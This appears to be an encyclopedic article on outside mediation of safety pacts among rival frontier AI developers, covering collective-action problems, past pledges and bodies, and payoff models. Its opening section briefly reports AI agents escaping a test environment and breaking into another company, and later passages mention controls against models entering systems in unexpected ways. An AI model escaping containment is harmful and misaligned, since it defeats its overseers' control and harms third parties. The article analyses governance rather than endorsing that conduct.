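# Third-party mediation of safety agreements among rival AI developers

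## What a mediator does and why rival AI developers might need one

In third-party mediation of AI safety agreements, an outside party helps competing AI companies agree on a shared safety commitment. These companies are frontier developers, which build models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The main American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (largely through Google DeepMind), Meta and SpaceXAI, the Elon Musk company that many people still call xAI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers trail them by about six to seven months. A safety agreement can cover testing, security, incident reporting, release or the pace of development.

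The question became urgent in 2026 because AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's new code as of May. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By September, the heads of the largest developers were calling for a slower pace.

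### Everyone would go second

These companies usually say they would slow down if the others did. In January 2026 an interviewer at Davos asked Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. "I think so," he replied, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). In June Anthropic wrote, in a passage that Lawfare quoted, that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told reporters in July that pacing was in everyone's interest. On 12 September the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

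Developers face a collective action problem, in which every member of a group would gain if all of them acted but each loses by acting alone. A developer that slows down while its rivals carry on will lose customers, investors and good researchers to whoever releases the better model, as Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. Slowing down alone also does little for safety, since the rival's model comes out anyway. A developer that carries on while the others slow down benefits commercially from their restraint. So each one waits for the others to slow down, even if all of them would prefer a slower race. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of frontier developers, describes each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI and signed in a personal capacity,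 added that no actor is willing to stop alone.

Axios called this situation a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each side would do better to cheat even if it were certain that the other would comply. The companies' own statements describe a milder assurance problem, in which each would comply if it were confident enough that the others would. Which problem they actually face matters a great deal to a mediator, because an outsider can help supply confidence, but a company that would cheat in any case needs a penalty.

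Some developers have slowed down without waiting for their rivals. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which it says in *People must remain in control of the future* came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also set a 14-day hold after training each new model, during which staff may not use the model for research on its successor's capabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. But these steps were short, and each company chose its own timing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presents his company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. No developer has promised a long slowdown regardless of what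 its rivals do.

Amodei thinks an AI company can influence its rivals by example. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He says those companies then took much more interest in the practice. This is his account of his own company, and he evidently doesn't think setting an example is enough, since he asks for legislation in the same essay.

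A law would bind every company in its jurisdiction at once, so none would have to go first. But in early September the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to agree on a framework for pacing themselves, in a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026). Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord) later that month. By the start of December there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. Mediation is mostly a proposal for this interval, in which the companies say they want common rules and no authority has imposed any.

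### Six roles in one dispute

A mediator helps rivals reach their own agreement and has no power to impose one. People often use the word loosely for any neutral outsider, so it helps to compare how several kinds of outsider would handle the same dispute.

Suppose developer A publicly calls for outside testers to have each new model for 90 days before its release, and developer B offers 14. Real developers disagree about this too. Hassabis has proposed that companies share new models with a standards body 30 days before launch, Semafor reported. By Rodriguez's account, OpenAI released its Astra model even though outside testers had told the company they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

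- A convener brings A and B to the table and sets the agenda. The convener decides, for instance, whether to invite a third developer, and whether the talks cover only the number of days or also how much of the model the testers may see. A convener may go on to mediate, or may leave that to someone else.
- A mediator talks to both, often separately, and looks for terms that both would accept. Perhaps B has no objection to long tests and simply fears that A will launch first, in which case the mediator might suggest one testing period that applies to both companies on the same terms. Either company can still walk away.
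- An arbitrator hears both sides and decides. If the arbitrator says 40 days, the answer is 40 days, because A and B promised beforehand to accept the ruling.
- An auditor checks. The auditor has no say in the number, but once A and B have settled on it, the auditor finds out whether B's testers really had the model for that long and with the access that B had promised.
- A standards body writes rules for a whole class of cases: which models need testing, which tests count, when the clock starts. Companies then choose whether to adopt them. SAFA, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, belongs in this category.
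- A regulator compels. It can forbid B to release the model until the testing is over, whether or not B ever agreed to any testing.

In June 2026, the US government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order. The company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure, as Axios recounts in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Regulators, like mediators, can evidently end up in negotiations, but unlike a party to mediation, Anthropic could not walk away and release the models anyway.

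Embedded evaluators most resemble auditors. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that each developer give outside assessors, such as the evaluation group METR, ongoing access like an employee's so they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. It compares them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

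One body can hold several of these roles, but combining them makes mediation harder. B will tell a mediator what it would actually concede only if it trusts the mediator to keep that confidential. If the same people may later rule on the dispute or inspect B's offices, B has good reason to tell them only its public position.

### Three things that get in the way

Rivals may fail to reach an agreement even when it would suit them all. A third party might help remove three obstacles, though discussion is much more effective against two of them than against the third.

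One obstacle is that each side hides what it would accept. Suppose A would accept a minimum of 40 days and B a maximum of 50. Any number from 40 to 50 would be acceptable to both, but neither company knows this. A won't reveal its minimum because B would then offer exactly 40, and B won't reveal its maximum because A would then demand 50. A mediator can ask each company for its limit in confidence and then report only that a deal is possible.

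This works imperfectly because a company can bluff to a mediator too. If the mediator proposes the midpoint between the two limits, honest answers produce 45 days. If B pretends that its limit is 42, the midpoint falls to 41, which B prefers. But if A has also inflated its minimum to 48, the mediator sees no overlap and the talks fail, even though a deal was possible. Good mediators therefore spend much of their time on why each party wants its number. For example, a common start date could settle B's worry about launching second without any haggling over days.

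Real developers keep more than their bargaining limits private, including how capable their next model is and what precautions they take with it internally. OpenAI complained in November that it was making serious safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories worked to comparable standards. It also began publishing a commercially sensitive measure of its models' progress, hoping to establish a shared metric. A mediator could collect such information from every company at once, so that none has to disclose it alone.

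Neither side wants to be seen conceding first, either. If B publicly moves from 14 days to 40, A may treat 40 as the new starting point, and B's investors may wonder what is wrong with its models. A public offer also raises suspicion about motives. Anthropic published its call for a pause mechanism a week after it had filed confidential papers for a stock market listing, and Fortune (2026) reported that some observers suspected an attempt to stir up hype. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already accused the company of promoting rules that would slow its rivals. Anthropic rejects the charge, but a rival that half believes the accusation will discount whatever Anthropic offers. A mediator can propose the 45 days as its own idea, ask each company for a private yes or no, and announce the result only if both say yes. Neither company then has to concede to its competitor or refuse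 in public.

Talking cannot remove each side's doubt that the other will keep its word. After A and B agree on 45 days, B may find on day 20 that a third company has released something better. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause is understandable, but any company that signs an agreement with OpenAI has to take the reasoning behind it into account. A learns little from B's assurance that it will keep to the agreement, because a company that planned to cheat would say the same thing.

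A needs a way to see whether B is complying, and B must face consequences if it is not. Anthropic's pledge in June depended on verification, and Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for making any commitment on pace verifiable. Experts cited in Nolan's (2026) *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* say that the laboratories want neutral guidance with government backing, which could confirm that a slowdown is happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. A mediator can help the parties choose who will check compliance and what will follow a breach, but the checking is a separate job. A mediator also can't do much about a developer that never joined the negotiations. Amodei's case for legislation rests partly on this problem, because a single company outside the rules could endanger the public.

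### What the companies could agree on

The weight of these obstacles depends on how much an agreement asks. Roughly from the least demanding to the most, it could contain:

1. Sharing incident reports. Developers tell each other, or a common body, when a model escapes a test or someone misuses it. This costs some embarrassment and few sales. OpenAI proposed common reporting protocols in September, in OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*.
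2. Common tests. Everyone runs the same evaluations and reports the results in the same way. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, counts joint safety testing among the kinds of cooperation that could reduce catastrophic risk, though he warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from trying it.
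3. Security standards. Each developer meets a minimum level of protection against thieves who want its models and against models that break out. This takes staff and money. Anthropic alone says that it found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.
4. Release conditions. No model goes on sale until it has passed certain tests or spent a set time with outside testers, as in the dispute between A and B. The company now gives up revenue. It can keep building in the meantime, which is why ChinaTalk does not count longer testing before release as pacing.
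5. Limits on pace. Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping all development. Developers might cap computing power or restrict the use of AI in AI research. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to build its successors. He also warns that some forms of coordination on pace are legally difficult and will need government support.
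6. A coordinated pause. Several developers stop specified work under the same conditions. Anthropic's statement in June covered a temporary pause, but Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, so a mediator would have to ask what the company still has in mind.

The order isn't strict, and a tough security standard could easily cost more than a two-week delay in release. Still, doubt about whether others will comply matters most for the last two items. Everyone can see when B puts a model on sale too early, but B could break a limit on AI-run research entirely inside its own data centres, and would gain far more than by leaving out an incident report. Amodei ranks possible agreements between governments in much the same way, according to ABC News. He thinks a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses is the most feasible, tests before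 release are harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI is harder still.

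## Agreements that outside parties have brokered or hosted since 2023

Since 2023, frontier developers have signed at least four joint safety pledges that governments hosted or co-signed. They have also founded an industry association, started planning a standards body, and tested each other's models once. As far as the public record shows, no independent party mediated any of these arrangements in the strict sense. Governments with interests of their own convened the pledges, and the companies arranged the rest among themselves.

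### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration secured voluntary commitments from seven companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (ANSI, *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust*, 2023). In September Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and White House chief of staff Jeff Zients convened a second group of eight, including the chipmaker Nvidia, the Canadian developer Cohere, and software companies such as Adobe and Salesforce. Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16. Neither Musk's xAI nor any Chinese developer signed.

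The administration's leverage was the prospect of regulation. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the commitments as steps for companies to take while officials worked urgently on regulatory action. The signatories said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same matters took effect. The next administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI and the threat of regulation ended, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

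The companies made eight commitments. They promised to have testers attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to share information about risks with each other and with governments, to reward outsiders who find flaws, and to protect their model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They also promised to mark AI-generated images and sound, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, research harms to society, and work on problems such as climate change.

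The wording gave companies a lot of latitude. The July version applied only to models more powerful than the current industry frontier, so under a literal reading it might never cover a release from a company slightly behind the leaders. The September version instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that the 16 companies had kept their promises. They turned 30 phrases from the commitments into yes-or-no tests, such as whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently made all 480 judgements and agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only for evidence it had itself published by the end of 2024.

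The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, then Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The item with the lowest average was the security of model weights, on which 11 companies scored zero. The paper gives this average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, and the company scores it reports fit the lower figure. The second-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the US government. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them.

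These scores measure disclosure, which the companies had promised only in the commitment on public reporting. A company that had excellent security but disclosed nothing about it would score zero for security. Vague wording in the commitments raised some scores, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step towards aims as broad as protecting children. The highest score, 92% for marking AI-generated content, is due in good part to the eight companies that made no image or audio models and so had nothing to mark.

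The study also cannot show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. The seven companies that signed in July averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better. They think the main fault was in the design, because nobody set up a way to monitor what companies did or to inform the public about it. One of their remedies, which any future convener could easily copy, is for each company to publish a report six months after signing on what it did about each promise.

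### An industry forum and a summit deadline

Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* records that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum soon after the July 2023 announcement. The Forum is a non-profit industry association, not run by any outside party, that promotes safety research, best practice and information sharing. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The White House may still have had some influence on the Forum's creation, because the commitments included a promise to set up or join a body for sharing information, and founding the Forum was a way to keep that promise.

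In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models and their safeguards, threats from people who want to misuse models, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. The reports circulate among the members, which protects a company that admits to a problem but makes it hard for outsiders to tell how often companies report one.

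Forum members averaged 74% in the study by Wang and colleagues, compared with 41% for the other signatories. Membership may have helped, since the Forum publishes technical guidance intended partly to make voluntary commitments easier to meet. But its members were also among the largest developers, with more staff to write safety documents, and the study cannot separate the two explanations. The scores also stop at the end of 2024, before the agreement on sharing information existed.

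The British and South Korean governments obtained a more specific promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not do so. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The hosts could not penalize companies that failed to publish, but they could offer signatories publicity, and anyone could check whether a company had published its framework on time.

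METR counted 12 published frameworks among the 20 signatories in March 2025, a month after the deadline. Of these, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, and xAI's was still a draft. The summit therefore deserves some credit for at most the other eight, which is still a decent result for two governments with little power over most of these companies. The count shows only that the documents exist. Each company set its own thresholds and can change them, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it added its clause about competitors.

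### Two rivals with no outsider

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models without a convener or mediator. Each company ran its own safety tests, with some of the models' usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings in August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, were more likely than its own models to cooperate with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer far more factual questions than its reasoning models did, but gave fewer made-up answers.

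Several conditions made it easier for the two companies to manage without outside help. There were only two of them, and they exchanged access at the same time, so neither had to go first. The models were already on sale, so neither company exposed its next product or lost revenue. Each could also see whether the other had done what it agreed to do. Few of these conditions would hold for an agreement among five developers about models still in training.

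This cooperation took place during a commercial dispute. The same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of use, though it said access for safety testing would continue. The two companies could evidently keep a narrow safety exchange separate from their other disputes, which is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to mediate between them.

### The plan for SAFA

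SAFA would replace occasional exchanges with a permanent body. The idea goes back to Hassabis's July 2026 proposal for an American standards body funded mostly by industry. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies had started talking before Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

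The three companies modeled SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA writes rules for brokers, examines them, and can fine or expel them. But a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA, and the law requires most brokerage firms to belong. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that SAFA would start without government oversight. Its founders have not set out its enforcement powers, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Unless that changes, a company that dislikes one of SAFA's rules could presumably leave.

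The companies had originally wanted federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator. Stan reports that the order stalled because it failed to win enough support inside the administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese retelling of The Information's story, attributes the delay to public opposition from Meta head Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia head Jensen Huang. Both accounts may well be right, since officials who disliked the order could have cited industry's objections. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government took any further part.

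This gave the three companies a reason to agree, since only an agreement would bring the government in. But there is no report that the White House offered anyone to help them reach it, and its request went only to companies that already agreed on the main point. A mediator would probably have spent more time with Zuckerberg and Huang, who object for different reasons. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Huang disputes the danger itself. The Straits Times reported that on 14 September he called predictions of catastrophe irresponsible and "not grounded on science". A mediator might find terms that leave Zuckerberg enough independence, but better terms won't persuade Huang, because he doesn't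 think there is a problem to solve.

SAFA's planned work covers much of what safety agreements could contain. According to 李, it would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group has not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources to do more.

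Meta and many open-source developers would be outside the first round of assessments. But SAFA would define what counts as a frontier model, so it could include them later if their models became capable enough. Unless the founders open up the membership, they will decide when the rules apply to competitors that had no part in writing them. Cohere's chief executive has already accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel".

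The choice of leader could ease some of this suspicion. Candidates under discussion include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. ETV Bharat reports that the companies have approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, though 李 cautions that they had not contacted everyone on the list. A leader with standing in both parties might well win the trust of companies outside the founding three, but would still owe the job, and probably the budget, to the founders.

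SAFA does not appear to have launched. One news aggregator describes it as already existing, but September reports citing people familiar with the work describe only a plan to launch it at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It may also achieve less than its founders hope. According to 李, one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up a new organisation. The criticism has some merit, because the same three companies helped to found the Forum in 2023 with similar aims.

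### The Accord

On 29 September, two weeks after OpenAI confirmed the talks about a standards body, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the Accord at the White House. It is one page long. Each company developing or deploying frontier models should have four layers of control, as National Law Review sets them out:

1. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use. The text specifically mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that get into technical systems in unintended ways.
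2. An internal team checks whether these controls work and whether anyone has fixed the problems they bring up.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports of both and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. This is the only part of the Accord that requires them to deal with each other.

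The White House could make little credible threat of safety regulation. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) had described a policy in June that relied on voluntary cooperation and focused on cybersecurity and national security. Trump's order that month asked companies to give the government early access to their models, but cut the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). But the government had also frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight that June, so developers had fairly good reasons to stay on good terms with the president, whether or not they expected legislation.

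Meta and Nvidia are the most surprising signatories, because their chiefs had opposed new AI regulation only weeks before. They probably signed because under the Accord each company monitors its own models, hires its own auditor and reports to its own board, which is close to what Zuckerberg says he wants. Apart from the meetings, the Accord contains no common rule that a competitor could use against him. The White House seems to have got all six signatures by leaving out the kind of coordination that divided the companies over SAFA. The six do not include Microsoft or Amazon, which both signed in 2023, or any Chinese developer.

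Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. National Law Review notes that it carries no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. The Accord also doesn't specify who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor should test or what the board committee must do about bad news. According to the text, it may make sense over time to turn these steps into law.

The Accord goes further than the 2023 commitments because outside auditors are supposed to check each company. But the companies don't have to publish the auditors' findings or share them with each other. If developer B's auditor confirms to B's board that B's controls work, developer A learns nothing unless B chooses to tell it. The audits may well make each company safer, but so far they do little to assure companies that their rivals are acting safely.

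### Dates for the Accord

The signatories set no deadlines in September, and the follow-up fell to a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the group adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day window to work out how the government should handle AI. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models.

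On 3 December the task force and the six companies met and agreed on deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. It is also to announce by then a process for controls that ensure its models don't access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reports that draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity are due the same day. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for their controls, and an independent committee of each board is to meet and review compliance with the Accord.

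Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgement that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". This is true to the extent that outsiders can now ask on 1 January who has hired an auditor. The end of January is also about two weeks before the task force's 120 days run out, so its members could use the first results in their advice.

The deadlines are less strict than they appear, though. The White House said that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January. A company only has to hire an auditor to meet the December deadline, and Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that nobody has set a date for finishing an audit. The same article, from a small outlet, says that the task force and the companies will communicate through the Frontier Model Forum.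 Larger outlets don't seem to have confirmed this. If so, the Forum will need to represent companies outside its old membership, since neither Nvidia nor xAI belonged to it at the end of 2024.

### The Paris call

In November 2026 Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway joined ten AI companies in the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere and the French developer Mistral. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, according to BetaKit. The call remains open to new signatories.

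The companies agreed to allow some independent testing of their models, to give early warning of problems and to shut systems down when things go wrong. They also promised to disclose their frontier models' capabilities and risks, and to develop and follow common technical standards. As written, these commitments require more joint action than the Accord does, since the warnings and standards are only useful if the companies share them. BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. The governments that signed have little leverage over the American developers, except that they might one day restrict access to their own markets.

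Cohere signed the Paris call even though its chief executive had attacked the leading American developers two months earlier. He had objected to who writes the rules and who gets to take part, but he also said that AI needs guardrails. The call gave Cohere a place among the signatories from the start, alongside its own government, which may have been enough to persuade it to sign. The lack of enforcement would also have made signing easier.

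Google's absence from the Paris call is harder to explain. Google signed the Accord and is helping to build SAFA, so it evidently doesn't object to safety agreements as such. It may have disliked particular terms, or seen little to gain from a text that the American government had not signed. A convener who wanted to widen the call would do well to ask Google privately for its reason.

### Why none of this was mediation

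The two administrations in Washington fail the strict test because they had their own policies to advance and, at least in principle, the power to impose them. The British and South Korean governments came closer in 2024 because they had little power over most of the signatories. But they were hosts seeking support for a public pledge, and no public account describes them carrying offers between rivals. The Forum belongs to its members, and SAFA would belong to its founders. Mediators often work in confidence, so somebody may have passed messages between these companies without reporters finding out.

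The record therefore doesn't show whether an independent mediator would do better. It does give a fair idea of what companies will sign without one. They have made promises about their own testing, security, reporting and internal controls, usually in words each company can interpret for itself. No group of them has publicly agreed on a common waiting period before release or a common limit on the pace of development.

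| Agreement | Convener and leverage | Who signed, who stayed out | Main promises | How anyone checks | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Biden administration; prospect of regulation | 16 companies; not xAI or any Chinese developer | Eight commitments on testing, security, reporting and research | No mechanism | Average score of 53%; weight security weakest at 17% (Wang and colleagues) |
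| Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement (2025) | The members themselves; no outside leverage | All Forum members | Share weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities | Members see each other's reports | No public measure |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | British and South Korean governments; publicity and a deadline | 20 companies in the end, including some from China | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Anyone can look for the document | 12 of 20 published by March 2025, one as a draft |
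| OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests (2025) | None | Two companies | Test each other's released models | Each company sees the other's results | Both published their findings |
| SAFA (planned) | Three developers; White House asked them to agree first | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic; chiefs of Meta and Nvidia opposed a regulator | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Accredited auditors; enforcement powers undefined | Apparently not yet launched |
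| The Accord (2026) | Trump administration; presidential attention, little threat of regulation | Six companies; not Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer | Four layers of control; regular meetings | Auditors report to each company's board; no duty to publish | None yet; first deadline is 31 December 2026 |
| Paris call (2026) | Six governments co-signed; little leverage | Ten companies; not Google or Meta | Independent testing, early warning, emergency shutdown | Some independent testing; enforcement unclear | None yet |

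## What each company gains and loses by agreeing

Before talks on model releases or the pace of development, a convener needs to know what each company expects in four cases: everyone slows down, no one does, only that company does, or only its rivals do. For each case, the convener can ask in confidence about sales, position against rivals and the chance of a serious accident. The convener can also ask how likely the company thinks its rivals are to keep a promise, and then judge whether the company needs reassurance, compensation or the threat of a penalty.

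### Two equal developers

Suppose the only two developers, A and B, are equally capable and share a market worth 100. A disaster would cost each L, in the same units. Each chooses to race or slow down. The numbers in this example are invented to make the reasoning easy to follow.

| | A's sales | B's sales | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 50 | 50 | 20% |
| Both slow down | 45 | 45 | 5% |
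| A races alone | 80 | 15 | 15% |
| B races alone | 15 | 80 | 15% |

A's expected result is its sales minus L times the risk. If B slows down, A gets 45 − 0.05L by slowing down too and 80 − 0.15L by racing. Racing brings in 35 more but adds 10 percentage points of risk, so A does better to slow down only if L is above 350. If B races, A gets 15 − 0.15L by slowing down and 50 − 0.20L by racing. Racing again brings in 35 more but adds only 5 points of risk, so A does better to slow down only if L is above 700. The same holds for B.

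When L is below 350, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. But when L is above about 33, both would be better off if both slowed down. Between those values they face a strict prisoner's dilemma, which a bare promise won't solve. At L = 200, for example, A gets 35 if both keep an agreement and 50 if it cheats while B complies. Suppose each company deposits 20 with a third party and loses the deposit if it races. Cheating now gets A only 30, so A would comply if it expected B to. If A also receives B's lost deposit whenever B alone cheats, A does better to slow down even if B races, because it gets 5 by slowing down and −10 by racing.

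When L is between 350 and 700, the companies face an assurance problem. At L = 400, A gets 25 if both slow down, 20 if it races alone, −30 if both race and −45 if it slows down alone. If A thinks B will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 25p − 45(1 − p) to A and racing is worth 20p − 30(1 − p), so A does better to slow down only when p is above 0.75. In general, p must be above 700/L − 1, which falls to 40% at L = 500 and about 17% at L = 600. Above L = 700, each company does better to slow down whatever the other does, so there is little for a mediator to do.

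Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, name five factors that help AI companies cooperate, and each corresponds to something in the example:

- High trust is the probability p.
- Shared upside is what both get by slowing down together, here sales of 45 each at a 5% risk.
- Low exposure means that a company which slows down alone doesn't fall far below that, as it does here with 15.
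- Low advantage means that a company which races alone doesn't gain much, as it does here with 80.
- Shared downside is the harm that both suffer if both race.

A convener can work on several of these at once. If one company cheats, new terms might cut its sales from 80 to 70 and raise the other's from 15 to 25, perhaps because the other finds out sooner. At L = 400, the required confidence would then drop from 75% to 25%. Changing the terms could well be easier than persuading A to trust B three times as much.

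### How real companies differ from A and B

The example treats L as a given, but a company could hardly lose 400 if its half of the market is worth 50. Askell and colleagues note that a company may underweight the worst disasters because it can't pay for more harm than its assets cover. L can still be large if the 100 is the market's value for only one year and a disaster would also wipe out what the company would earn in later years. The people who run a company may also count harm to themselves and to everyone else as part of L.

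In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that care only about profit and can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at its own steady rate. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits becomes possible. The model produces the same three regions as the example. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, both racing and pacing are stable when it is intermediate, and only pacing is stable when it is high.

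The model also implies that two companies level with each other, and with safety research, would gain from pacing together if the yearly risk of disaster from racing is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of the companies' top speed, and α − β is how fast profits grow when both companies develop at top speed. If profits would grow by 10% a year and safety research moves half as fast as the companies could, pacing lowers that growth by 5 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if it removes a disaster risk of at least 5% a year. Patient companies find pacing easier because they put more weight on the later profits that a disaster would destroy. Pacing is harder to sustain when a company can hide its progress for a time, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

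*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues, to the contrary, that a catastrophe cancels out of each side's calculation because it would hit both, leaving only the fear of coming second. The catastrophe doesn't cancel out in the example because A reduces the risk from 20% to 15% even by slowing down alone. If the risk instead stayed at 20% unless both slowed down, A would never slow down alone, however large L was, although a joint slowdown would be stable above L = 233. Each company's decision therefore depends heavily on whether it believes its own restraint affects the risk, and a convener should ask this directly.

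More companies make the problem harder. Each of the five main American developers has four rivals, and one defector could spoil the agreement for the rest. If the rivals decide independently, a company has to be about 93% confident in each to be 75% confident that all four will comply. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues which found that splitting an industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed.

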